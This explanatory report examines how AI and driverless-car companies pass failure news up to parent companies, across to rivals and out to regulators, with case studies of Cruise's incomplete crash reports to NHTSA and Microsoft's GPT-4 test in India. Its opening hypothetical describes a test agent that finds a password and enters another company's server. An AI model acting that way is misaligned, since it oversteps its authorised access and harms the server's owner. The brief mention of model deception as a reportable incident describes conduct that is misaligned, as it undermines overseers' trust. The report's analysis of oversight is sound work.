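# Mandatory incident reporting within corporate groups and between organisations

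## Who learns of a failure, and who must tell

Incident reporting means telling people who were not there that a system has failed or nearly failed. Airlines, hospitals, drug makers and nuclear plants have done it for decades, partly because the law requires it and partly by choice. AI developers started late. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries. They found that by July 2025 only China and the European Union had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, which covers systems with many different uses, such as large language models. California and New York have since passed their own laws.

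The people closest to a failure, such as an engineer reading logs, a support worker or a customer, usually learn of it first. The news doesn't spread far on its own. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers who had trouble with a product told the shop or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% of the time and a government agency 10% of the time. Everyone further away depends on someone who chooses to tell them or is required to. If the company where the failure happened belongs to a larger group, its owner is in the same position, and local managers largely decide what the owner hears. Researchers have written a good deal about what AI developers should tell governments, but very little about what an AI lab should tell the company that controls it.

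### Four directions

Suppose an engineer at an AI lab discovers that a software agent under test found a password and used it to enter another company's server. The news could go to four places.

A report of the failure could go to the parent company, its board or its safety committee, who can halt the tests, pay for a repair or warn the group's other labs. It could also go to separately owned organisations, including rivals, who may be running the same test with the same flaw. A regulator, or whatever body the law designates, could receive it too, and can investigate and compare the event with others. The report could also go to the affected party, here the owner of the server, who needs to change the password and find out what the agent did.

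These readers need different information at different times. The server's owner needs to know immediately which machine was involved and on which day. A rival lab can wait a few weeks but wants the mechanism of the failure in some detail, which the first lab's lawyers will be most reluctant to share. Telling one reader does not inform the others, so a lab can report to a regulator on time and still leave its own parent company to learn of the failure from the news.

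### Parents, subsidiaries and what each one knows

A company is a legal person, so it can own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. A parent company controls another company, called a subsidiary, usually by holding most or all of the subsidiary's shares. A parent and its subsidiaries make up a corporate group. SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026) uses typical wording, in which "SpaceX Group" means SpaceX together with its consolidated subsidiaries. Two companies are affiliates if one controls the other or both have the same controller, so two subsidiaries of one parent are affiliates. A branch is an office of a company, often in another country, and is not a separate legal person. Contractors, which work for a fee, and partners, which cooperate under an agreement, are outside the group and answer to their own owners.

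Courts commonly treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work, which lawyers call imputed knowledge. This generally does not extend to other companies, even within the same group. A parent that owns every share in a subsidiary is not, for that reason alone, treated as knowing what the subsidiary's engineers know or held liable for what they did. A statute or a contract can change that, and so can a court on particular facts, such as when the parent itself took charge of the work that went wrong. These rules do not establish who actually knows about a failure. A head office and its foreign branch are one legal person, but head office may know nothing about what the branch manager saw last week.

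SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, bought xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, in February 2026, and the deal shows why an owner might want the separation. According to Reuters' *The sale of xAI comes with tax, financial and legal benefits* (2026), which relied on unnamed people familiar with the deal, Musk kept xAI as a wholly owned subsidiary instead of merging it fully into SpaceX. This kept xAI's debts, contracts and legal liabilities separate from SpaceX's and let xAI continue running its own operations. Gary Simon, a corporate lawyer, told Reuters that "corporate insulation of stockholders from liability is a key reason" to buy a business in this way.

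*What the xAI acquisition means for a SpaceX IPO* (TaxProf Blog, 2026) cautioned in March that all outside knowledge of the deal's structure was indirect or speculative. Later events fit the Reuters account. The lab was renamed SpaceXAI in July (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*) and SpaceX Super Intelligence in October (The Straits Times, *Virginia, Oregon sue Musk’s SpaceX*). It still appears in court as its own company. When the British lawmaker Jess Asato sued in London over sexualised images of her that users had made with Grok, SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC filed a defence dated 29 October (Hindustan Times, *SpaceX's AI subsidiary rejects liability in UK lawmaker’s lawsuit*).

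Whether a parent is liable for a subsidiary's failures is separate from what the parent knows about them. SpaceX evidently knows a fair amount about its lab. *SpaceX absorbs xAI in $1.25T merger ahead of record IPO* (BetaNews, 2026) notes that public records list SpaceX as "managing member" of X.AI Holdings, the owner with the power to run the company. Before selling shares to the public, SpaceX also published a securities filing that disclosed a wide range of legal and regulatory risks around Grok, according to Swift's *SpaceX US securities filing reveals xAI details, insight into AI regulatory risks* (2026). So some information does reach the parent, because investors are entitled to it. But such a filing covers risks that matter to the share price, and an agent that escaped from a test and did no damage would probably never appear in one. A parent that benefits from the legal separation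 may even prefer not to ask, since an owner that knew of a danger and let it continue is easier to sue than one that did not know.

Google DeepMind is part of Google, whose parent company is Alphabet. Demis Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive on 5 August 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*), and Koray Kavukcuoglu has headed the lab since then (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). Sundar Pichai, who runs both Google and Alphabet, announced the changes (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*). Hassabis became chairman of DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and Kavukcuoglu had moved from London to California the year before to be closer to Google's leaders (Morris, *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها*, an interview with Kavukcuoglu in Arabic).

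Bad news may well reach the top of Alphabet quickly, because Hassabis holds a post at both ends and the head of the lab works near the people he answers to. But it would travel through personal relationships, which last only as long as those people stay in their jobs. A reporting duty is supposed to work even when the chairman and the chief executive don't speak to each other.

### Reporting, sharing and response

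The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In its May 2026 issue brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, the Forum complains that people use the three terms in the title interchangeably and sets out to distinguish them.

The Forum uses "information sharing" to mean the continuing exchange of safety-relevant knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. It happens in anticipation of problems, and all of these groups both give and receive information. It depends on trust, because companies stop contributing once they fear that what they share will lead to a penalty or a lawsuit, or help a competitor. The Forum's members have shared some kinds of safety information under a voluntary agreement since March 2025.

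Incident reporting is when a company formally notifies a designated authority that a qualifying event has occurred, so that the authority can exercise oversight. The reporting goes one way, from company to authority. The law usually requires it, though a company can also report voluntarily.

Incident response means containing the damage and recovering from it, under time pressure and with incomplete facts. The developer's own technical, legal and security staff lead it, and outside investigators or government agencies join in serious cases. The Forum points out that a government can require companies to send reports without gaining the ability to act on them.

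The Frontier Model Forum argues that companies will sensibly share less if taking part in an information-sharing forum can trigger a legal duty to report. It also argues that a short deadline will produce unreliable reports if it assumes the company has already found the root cause. Both arguments seem right, but they come from a body whose members would be filing the reports. Two days later, the Forum told a workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, that it plays no part in mandatory incident reporting.

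The Forum's scheme does not fully cover the four directions. Sharing covers news that goes across, and reporting covers news that goes out. Affected parties appear only among the participants in incident response. No category covers news that goes up, because the brief treats "the developer" as a single actor that either knows something or does not, and it does not discuss parents and subsidiaries. That simplification does little harm for a small independent lab, but for a lab two levels below a listed parent it leaves out the first step, which is passing the news up the group.

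### What counts as an incident, and what is compulsory

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its authorised limits. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The line between them is not always clear, and writers disagree about where to draw it. The agent that entered the server, for example, exceeded its limits even if it broke nothing.

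Wei and Heim use "incident" for both harm and near misses, and said in July 2025 that no consensus definition existed. Definitions still differed a year later, when *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compared those in use. The AI Incident Database, a public collection to which anyone can submit cases, includes "near harm" events. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, counts an event only if harm followed. Among the new statutes, the EU's defines a "serious incident" by the harm done, while California's "critical safety incident" also includes one kind of deception by a model that raises the risk of catastrophe. There is also no settled way to count incidents. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether the same model failing in the same way at forty customers is one incident or forty. In a corporate group, the answer could determine whether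 several subsidiaries each see a small local fault or the parent sees a large one.

Near misses matter because they are so common. An organisation that passes on news only when somebody gets hurt discards most of its evidence. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. Another estimate is that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events.

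Reporting is mandatory when a rule requires it. The rule may be a statute, a contract with a customer, or a policy that a parent company imposes on its subsidiaries. Voluntary reporting leaves the decision to the person or company that knows of the incident. In the industries that Wei and Heim studied, legal mandates mostly cover serious harm, and voluntary systems collect reports of the rest.

There is evidence that mandatory reporting works for serious events. One analysis attributes 90% of the reports in MedWatch, the US Food and Drug Administration's main database, to device manufacturers that were legally required to report. Kesari's 2023 study found that when states made companies tell the attorney general about data breaches, consumers filed on average 10.1% fewer complaints about identity theft, perhaps because companies took more care.

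The best-known voluntary system is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs the system and removes identifying details from the reports. With some exceptions, the aviation regulator cannot use the reports to punish anyone. But when the US railway regulator copied the model, again with NASA in charge, only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers, who compete hard and guard their technical details, would behave more like the airlines than the railways.

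The Forum would leave near misses to voluntary channels because broad mandates make important reports hard to find among trivial ones. Dixon and Frase of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whose work Sidhu and colleagues discuss, would require companies to report all incidents and near misses. There are hundreds of near misses for every serious harm, so the Forum's concern about volume is fair when reports go to a government office with a small staff. The concern is much weaker inside a group, where a parent company can set a lower reporting threshold for its subsidiaries and hire people to read the reports.

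### Why the news stops

Sometimes nobody recognises a failure, and a duty to report then does nothing. An AI system's failure may look like ordinary output, or its effects may be spread so thinly that no single user notices them. Automated monitors catch many incidents but far from all. Yan and colleagues (2025), cited by Sidhu and colleagues, found that people, not monitors, had reported 38.3% of the incidents in a set of generative-AI cloud services. The signs may also be split between the developer, a cloud provider and a company that built the model into its own product, so that each sees only a part that means little alone. Other high-risk industries look for near misses systematically, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely used equivalent for AI.

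In other cases people see the event, but no one has the job of reporting it. The Frontier Model Forum describes how information can fail to reach the people it would help most when nobody is clearly responsible for receiving it or acting on it. It is discussing sharing between organisations, but the same thing happens inside a company when a security team tells its own manager, the manager fixes the fault, and no procedure mentions the parent company. The parent then never hears about the fault, even though everyone has behaved properly. The solution is to name a recipient and assign someone to write to them. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center fills this role for a range of emergencies. Whoever has the news calls one number, and the Center forwards reports of incidents such as oil spills and train accidents to the responsible agency.

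Companies also conceal failures by staying silent, reading the rules to their own advantage or lying. Wei and Heim describe US carmakers who, faced with unclear requirements about which defect documents to hand over, denied that defects existed, gave the regulator confusing answers or denied that a problem had to do with safety. One of them later recalled its cars for the problem the regulator had identified. Some state laws on data breaches exempted encrypted data, and companies did not report thefts in which the thief had also taken the encryption key, which was arguably lawful. In states that closed this gap, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

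According to Wei and Heim, one of the main reasons individuals do not report is fear of being identified and of the reprisals or damaged reputation that may follow, and this fear persists even where reports are anonymous. If the law makes a company give names to a government body, staff also become warier of the company's internal reporting system. A badly drafted duty to inform the regulator can therefore reduce what a parent company learns from its own staff.

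## Cruise and General Motors: a subsidiary's incomplete report

General Motors (GM) bought the San Francisco company Cruise in 2016 and by 2023 owned about 79% of its holding company. Cruise began running driverless taxis in the city in September 2021 and charging for rides in June 2022. On 2 October 2023, one of its cars dragged an injured woman along a street. Cruise then sent the federal road safety agency two written reports that omitted the dragging, and GM pressed it to send a complete one.

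Most public information about those days comes from an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with a California regulator on 25 January. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former Cruise employees and contractors. It worked for Cruise and GM jointly and did not interview the regulators who said that Cruise had kept facts from them.

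### The crash

At about 9:29 p.m. a Nissan with a human driver crossed Market Street and hit a woman who was walking across 5th Street against the light. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a Cruise car, and the Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car braked, hit her at about 18.6 miles per hour and ran over her. It stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then drove on for about 20 feet with her underneath, reaching 7.7 miles per hour.

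Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired, traced the second movement to the car's collision-detection software. The laser sensors had largely stopped detecting the woman just before the impact, so the software placed her beside the car and classified the crash as a side collision. The car therefore pulled over, whereas a frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but its map marked the edge of that lane incorrectly.

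Exponent concluded that the car may not have been able to avoid hitting the woman, but an attentive human driver would have felt the impact and stopped to look. Cruise wrote in its statement on the findings that its car "unavoidably" struck her, which is firmer than Exponent's conclusion.

### Who at Cruise knew

A contractor who reached the scene that night saw blood and skin two to three car lengths from where the car had come to rest, and photographed the trail. Cruise had his pictures in its incident database by 2:23 a.m. The car's 45-second video, which shows the dragging, was ready at 2:14 a.m. Nobody knew it was there until 6:28 a.m., because Cruise's system alerted staff only after processing all the other data from the car.

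Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, worked out from other data that the car had probably moved with the woman beneath it. He posted this at 3:45 a.m. in a chat channel with 77 employees. More than 100 people attended a crisis meeting at 6 a.m. where participants discussed the dragging, and senior leaders discussed it again at 6:45.

The news reached the top of Cruise in a little over nine hours, but it didn't reach everyone who was about to talk to officials. Jeff Bleich, the chief legal officer, said he learned of the dragging at around noon on 3 October, after attending a meeting with a regulator about the crash. Two of the four employees who briefed city officials that afternoon had never seen the full video.

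Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with the press and wanted to correct early news stories that blamed the Cruise car and left out the Nissan. Overnight, the communications team had drafted a statement for reporters saying that the car came to a complete stop immediately after the impact, which they believed at the time. Senior members of the team knew after the 6:45 meeting that this was false, but the team kept giving the statement to reporters into the afternoon.

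At 12:40 p.m. the engineers asked whether Cruise should take its fleet off the road until they had a fix. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and Gil West, the chief operating officer, decided the data did not justify a pause. Cruise's driverless cars stayed on California's streets for another three weeks, until the state stopped them.

### What officials saw and heard

Cruise's staff planned to show officials the full video and wait for questions, an approach they described as letting the video speak for itself. Before meeting the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, they discussed the issues that might come up. According to notes from that session, Alicia Fenrick, a deputy general counsel, thought the car's movement was the "biggest issue". The team prepared an answer in case anyone asked about it.

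Nobody at NHTSA asked about the dragging because nobody there could see it in the video. Wood was playing the video from home, and his internet connection kept failing. At least two participants said he also paused it after the first impact to take questions and never restarted it. Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging either, and afterwards they marked the question about it "not discussed" in their notes.

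| Who | What happened on 3 October | When they got the full video |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Video failed in the morning meeting; Cruise did not mention the dragging | 3 October, 1:40 p.m. |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles | Cruise played a video, but the two sides disagree about which one and how much of it; Cruise did not mention the dragging | 13 October |
| City transport, police and fire officials | Video played properly; officials asked about the movement and Cruise confirmed it | Saw it in the meeting |
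| California Public Utilities Commission | Cruise telephoned and did not mention the dragging | 19 October |
| Reporters | Cruise showed a clip that ended before the dragging | Cruise refused to share it |

Once the video worked, the city officials had Cruise replay it as many as half a dozen times and asked whether the car had moved with the woman underneath. Cruise's disclosure therefore depended on whether an engineer's home internet connection could play the video properly.

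Officials at the Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses driverless cars in California, remembered seeing footage that ended at the first stop. Most of the Cruise employees present remembered playing the full video, with glitches. A forensic search of Wood's computer could not show which account was correct. The department learned of the dragging from another agency. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing the omission as one of its reasons.

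### Three written reports

Cruise also had to send NHTSA written reports under the agency's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021), which covers crashes that involve automated driving. NHTSA's *Consent Order*, signed with Cruise on 26 September 2024, sets out the version in force at the time. A company had to report a crash within one calendar day of receiving notice of it and update the report on the tenth day. If it later learned anything materially new, it had to send another update by the fifteenth of the following month. On the form, NHTSA asked for a written description of "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details".

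Cruise left these reports to a paralegal, who said he did not know about the dragging when he wrote the first one. He sent his draft for approval to Fenrick, another lawyer named Andrew Rubenstein, and Cruise's director of communications. The phrase "launching the pedestrian" was changed to "deflecting the pedestrian", and a line about the car being undamaged was removed. Nobody discussed adding the dragging, though Fenrick had identified it as the biggest issue that morning. The paralegal filed the report at 2:37 p.m. on 3 October, well before the deadline.

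For the second report, Cruise let the paralegal decide alone whether anything had changed. He asked colleagues for updates on the crash, especially on the woman's condition. An employee who dealt with the police replied that there was nothing new, meaning about her condition, but the paralegal took the reply to cover the crash as well. He filed a report saying there were no updates. Quinn Emanuel dates this report to 10 October, but the consent order gives the date as 11 October.

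On 13 October an NHTSA official told Cruise's staff that the agency had learned of the dragging only by watching the video they sent after the meeting. Cruise now knew that the regulator had noticed the omission, but it took another three weeks to correct the written record, and did so because General Motors insisted.

### What General Motors knew

After speaking with GM, Bleich asked a colleague for the first report, which he had never read, and asked whether any later report mentioned the second movement. None did. On 1 November he gave instructions to report the movement. Rubenstein thought this unnecessary, since Cruise was about to describe it in a recall notice. GM pressed again, and Bleich overruled Rubenstein. Cruise filed the corrected report on 3 November, twelve days before it was due.

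It is not clear when GM first learned of the dragging. Quinn Emanuel traced who knew what among Cruise's own staff on 2 and 3 October, but neither the firm nor the consent order gives a time at which anyone told GM. GM's managers could have read about the dragging on 6 October in *Forbes*, which quoted a San Francisco politician, and Vogt described it in a public blog post on 24 October. Quinn Emanuel was at work on 25 October. GM spoke with Bleich about the reports no later than 1 November.

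The missing date matters a good deal for judging GM. If its managers knew on 3 October, they let two incomplete reports go to a federal agency, but if they learned only on 24 October, they got the record corrected within ten days. Quinn Emanuel observed that Cruise largely operated independently of GM, which makes the later date plausible but doesn't prove it.

In a 2015 agreement with the Justice Department, GM admitted failing to disclose a defective ignition switch to NHTSA. By then it had acknowledged 15 deaths from the defect. That history may be why GM read the reporting duty more strictly than Cruise's lawyers did.

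### One crash, several companies

NHTSA addressed the Standing General Order to companies by name. It served the first version on 108 of them, including carmakers, electronics firms, AI developers and ride-hailing companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). Each named manufacturer or operator had to report a qualifying crash if it received notice of one (NHTSA, 2021).

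One company may build a driverless taxi, another may write its driving software and a third may run the service. Under the early versions of the order, each listed company that had notice of a crash had to file its own report, even if another had already filed. A parent and its subsidiary could therefore both owe reports on the same crash. Cruise's car was built on GM's Chevrolet Bolt, but the consent order deals only with Cruise's reports.

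NHTSA warns on its data page that the totals in its charts may exceed the real number of crashes, partly because several companies report the same crash with different details. Those differences can also help an agency see where to ask questions.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect on 16 June 2025. In a 2026 notice NHTSA described how the order now differs from earlier versions:

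- Companies have five days to report the most severe crashes, and report less severe ones monthly.
- Less severe crashes of automated cars count only above a threshold of property damage.
- Several companies no longer have to report the same crash, unless they hold different information about it.
- Companies no longer file updates at fixed intervals when they have nothing new to add, or monthly reports when they have had no crashes.

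The longer deadline would have made no difference to Cruise, which filed on time and already had the facts. The change to duplicate reports matters more to corporate groups. A second report is useful when the company filing it has made its own enquiries. NHTSA would have received the same omission twice if GM had simply copied Cruise's account. If GM had been required to ask what happened, the conversation with Bleich might have taken place on 3 October.

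The exception for different information keeps some of that protection. A parent that knew of a dragging its subsidiary had left out would presumably still have to report it. But someone at the parent would first have to read the subsidiary's report and notice the omission, and Cruise's chief legal officer had not read Cruise's report until GM raised the matter. The earlier rule had a similar weakness. The duty to report began only when a company received notice, so a subsidiary that kept a crash from its parent could keep the parent from having to report it.

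Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, had other objections to the new version. Its *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) criticised the new version for exempting some crashes that companies previously had to report and for doing little about underreporting. Its *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* added that companies may claim confidentiality for the written description of a crash, which is the part of the form where Cruise left out the dragging. NHTSA can still read a confidential description, but a journalist or witness who might recognise that it is incomplete cannot.

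### Concealment or bad management

Quinn Emanuel concluded in January 2024 that the evidence it had reviewed did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgement, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude. The best argument for this view is that people determined to hide the dragging would hardly have shared the full video. Cruise sent it to NHTSA less than three hours after the failed meeting and about an hour before filing the first report, and also showed it to the police.

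Other evidence is harder to explain as confusion. Cruise's team had prepared an answer about the dragging but did not give it when nobody asked. Colleagues of one employee who attended the Department of Motor Vehicles meeting recalled hearing that he was relieved officials had not noticed the dragging, and one remembered the phrase "we dodged a bullet". Quinn Emanuel argued that this relief does not prove there had been a plan to conceal it. That is a fair point about the meeting, but anyone who was relieved on 3 October could have called the department the next day to tell it about the dragging.

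Cruise later admitted to more than its lawyers had found. Shepardson (2024) reported the admission on 14 November in *GM self-driving unit Cruise admits to submitting false report*. According to the Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to "impede, obstruct, or influence" its investigation. Cruise had cooperated with the prosecutors, who saw some privileged documents and interviewed witnesses.

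Cruise's admission is strong evidence, but it was part of a bargain. In a deferred prosecution agreement, a company admits to a charge and prosecutors postpone the case as long as the company keeps to the terms, so no jury weighs the evidence. A company that needs its regulators' goodwill may accept a charge it could have fought. The wording of the admission would also cover someone who wanted to influence an investigation without hiding the crash from investigators.

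It seems likely that some Cruise staff realised officials had missed the worst part of the crash and chose not to point it out. The company probably did not set out to suppress the video. The paralegal may have been entirely honest, but that did not help Cruise. NHTSA asserted that Cruise knew of the dragging when it filed both reports, which treats its engineers' and executives' knowledge as the company's.

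An owner reading the paperwork could not have told concealment from bad management. Cruise's first two reports arrived on time, described a real crash and gave no sign that anything was missing.

### Penalties, and what the owner did

Cruise paid three penalties, all small for a business of this kind:

- NHTSA imposed a civil penalty of $1.5 million under the consent order of September 2024.
- The Justice Department's agreement of November 2024 carried a criminal fine of $500,000 and runs for three years.
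- The California Public Utilities Commission fined Cruise $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. Cruise had first offered $75,000.

Losing the right to operate in California did Cruise far more damage. It stopped driverless service everywhere in late October 2023, recalled the driving systems of 950 vehicles in November, and cut its workforce by 24% in December. When the Justice Department's inquiry became public in January 2024, Liedtke (2024) described it as an investigation of GM, but the resulting charge was against Cruise alone.

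Welch (2024) reported in *GM admits to 'numerous' failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* that GM publicly blamed poor leadership at Cruise. Most of Cruise's senior leaders left in December 2023, after Quinn Emanuel had advised the boards of both companies to evaluate them. Eleven employees who had some part in the briefings had left by the time the firm issued its report. Quinn Emanuel also recommended that a senior engineer or safety officer approve every crash report together with a regulatory lawyer, and that a new regulatory team answer to Cruise's chief executive under the board's oversight. None of its recommendations specified when Cruise had to tell GM about a serious crash.

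The consent order partly filled that gap. For two years, Cruise had to meet NHTSA every 90 days, and it undertook that GM's representatives would attend and take part. They would therefore hear what Cruise told NHTSA at the same time as the regulator did. GM also committed to supporting Cruise's compliance, and the order bound Cruise's parents and affiliates as well as Cruise. There was little time to test this arrangement before GM announced in December 2024, less than three months after NHTSA signed the order, that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi business.

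## OpenAI's board and Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India

Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, but did not control it, whereas General Motors owned most of Cruise and could insist on a corrected report. In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, on users of its Bing search engine in India. News of the test had to pass from Microsoft to OpenAI before it could reach OpenAI's directors, and former insiders say it reached them late.

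OpenAI's board of directors governed the nonprofit that controlled the company, and it could hire and dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. The Deployment Safety Board was a separate review panel that OpenAI and Microsoft ran together. In a 2023 description of its safety policies, Microsoft said the two companies had established the panel's processes in 2021 and had agreed on levels of capability that would trigger a review before a model's first release.

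### Microsoft's denial and its reversal

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI until he resigned in April 2024. That June he told The New York Times that Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4. Kokotajlo had heard from others that Microsoft did not get the panel's approval first. By his account, the panel learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely.

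Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, replied that the India tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the panel had approved it. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed that the claim about the India tests was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the article and that Microsoft denied it.

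Microsoft later confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 in India, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. The article relays an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, published in The New Yorker in April 2026. The date of the confirmation is unclear. A revised text of the 2024 Times article, reposted by The Lowdown Blog (2024), already says that Shaw "initially denied" the claims, so Microsoft had probably changed its position that year.

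Shaw may have been misinformed himself. In a February 2023 statement to Semafor, Microsoft said it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using "earlier models". Fortune (2023) reported that users in India seemed to have met the chatbot's odd behaviour months before it told a New York Times columnist that it loved him. Someone who asked about "the India tests" could easily have been told about an earlier test, much as Cruise's paralegal took a reply about the victim's condition to cover the whole crash. This is only a guess, but if it is right, Microsoft kept poor track of where an unreleased model was running.

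The evidence that Microsoft skipped the review is weaker than the evidence that it used GPT-4. Kokotajlo heard the story second-hand. Farrow and Marantz, who drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents, reported that Microsoft went ahead without clearance although OpenAI had advised against the test. Microsoft's 2023 policy document lists GPT-4 among the models the panel reviewed, but that review may have covered only the public release and not the test in India. Because Shaw mentioned a "predecessor", it is also unclear which body should have approved a test in 2022.

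If OpenAI did advise against the test, somebody there knew about it before it began, so OpenAI's managers could have told the directors without waiting for Microsoft.

### What the directors heard

Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI director, heard about the test informally after a board meeting, according to Madhyamam. Altman had not mentioned it. Windows Central gives a similar account, in which Altman attended the meeting but did not share the information. It also reports that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations.

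McCauley described the wider problem in video testimony in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. She said of the directors, "We did not have a high degree of confidence that we were informed," Courthouse News reported. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that three witnesses that day, including a former safety employee and a director who had voted to dismiss Altman, suggested that OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission. The jury ruled against Musk on 18 May, Fortune reported. His case concerned OpenAI's duties as a charity, so the verdict does not settle what the directors knew about India.

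McCauley's account of learning about the test by chance is plausible because nobody seems to have been responsible for telling her. This holds even though she had fallen out with Altman and Musk's lawyers used her testimony for their own purposes. The joint panel reviewed models for two companies, and a director who wanted to know whether a partner had skipped a review depended on Altman or on an employee happening to mention it.

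### A stolen discussion and a memo to the board

OpenAI's management did tell the directors about another failure. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered an internal OpenAI forum early in 2023 and taken details of staff discussions about the company's technology. Executives told employees and the directors in spring 2023 but did not tell the public, on the grounds that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners.

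In this case upward reporting seems to have worked, at least in that the directors knew a break-in had happened. It is less clear whether they learned how weak the company's defences were. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, had written a memo warning that OpenAI was poorly protected against espionage. According to his account, as summarised by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #8*, he shared the memo with the directors after a major security incident, and HR gave him an official warning for doing so.

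OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in 2024, mainly, it said, for leaking information in a document he shared with outside researchers. Aschenbrenner says the company told him that the memo was why it fired him instead of warning him again. OpenAI told the Times that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure. If his account is accurate, management was willing to tell the directors about a break-in but punished an employee for giving them his own assessment of the risk.

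### A committee that can stop a release

In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised into a corporate group headed by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation controls OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Under the terms Delaware's attorney general published when she accepted the restructuring, the Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board oversees how the group develops and releases models. The committee can demand extra safeguards or halt a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

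That is more power than anyone clearly had over the India test. But the committee can only stop what it hears about, and a partner that already has a copy of a model may not ask. The two companies also lost a formal link in July 2024, when Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board. Microsoft said it was satisfied with how OpenAI had rebuilt the board, according to CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*.

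### California's internal channel

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking for a way to raise concerns anonymously with directors, regulators and an independent organisation. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. OpenAI said it already had an anonymous integrity hotline.

California has since made part of this compulsory through SB 53, whose duties took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). The law mostly concerns what developers publish and report to the state, but it also added a chapter to the Labor Code on what employees can report inside the company. The full text is in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

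The duty to keep an internal channel falls on a "large frontier developer". This is a company that has trained a model, or begun to, using more than 10^26 computing operations, and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year together with its affiliates. It must give certain employees a reasonable way to disclose a danger anonymously, and it must then do two things:

- Each month, it updates the person who made the disclosure on the investigation and on any action it has taken.
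- At least once a quarter, it shares the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors.

If the employee has accused an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share the disclosure with that person, but the other directors still receive it. The exception does not forbid the company from showing the disclosure to the accused, and the law does not specify who runs the channel. If an employee reports a skipped review without knowing that an executive approved it, that executive will receive the report as usual.

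The channel is open only to a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections. The employee must believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53's transparency rules. A catastrophic risk involves a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage.

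SB 53 also prohibits retaliation against covered employees who disclose such matters to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. An employee who sues must first show that the disclosure probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate, independent reasons.

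SB 53 sets a penalty of up to $1 million for a developer that fails to report an incident to the state or to follow its own published safety framework. The penalty does not apply to a developer that fails to brief its directors each quarter, though an employee who suffers retaliation can seek a court order and legal fees.

### Whether the India test would have reached the directors

SB 53 would not have applied to OpenAI in 2022. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, about a fifth of SB 53's computing threshold, and OpenAI's revenue was then far below $500 million. Microsoft's revenue would not have counted, because SB 53 defines an affiliate by control and Microsoft did not control OpenAI.

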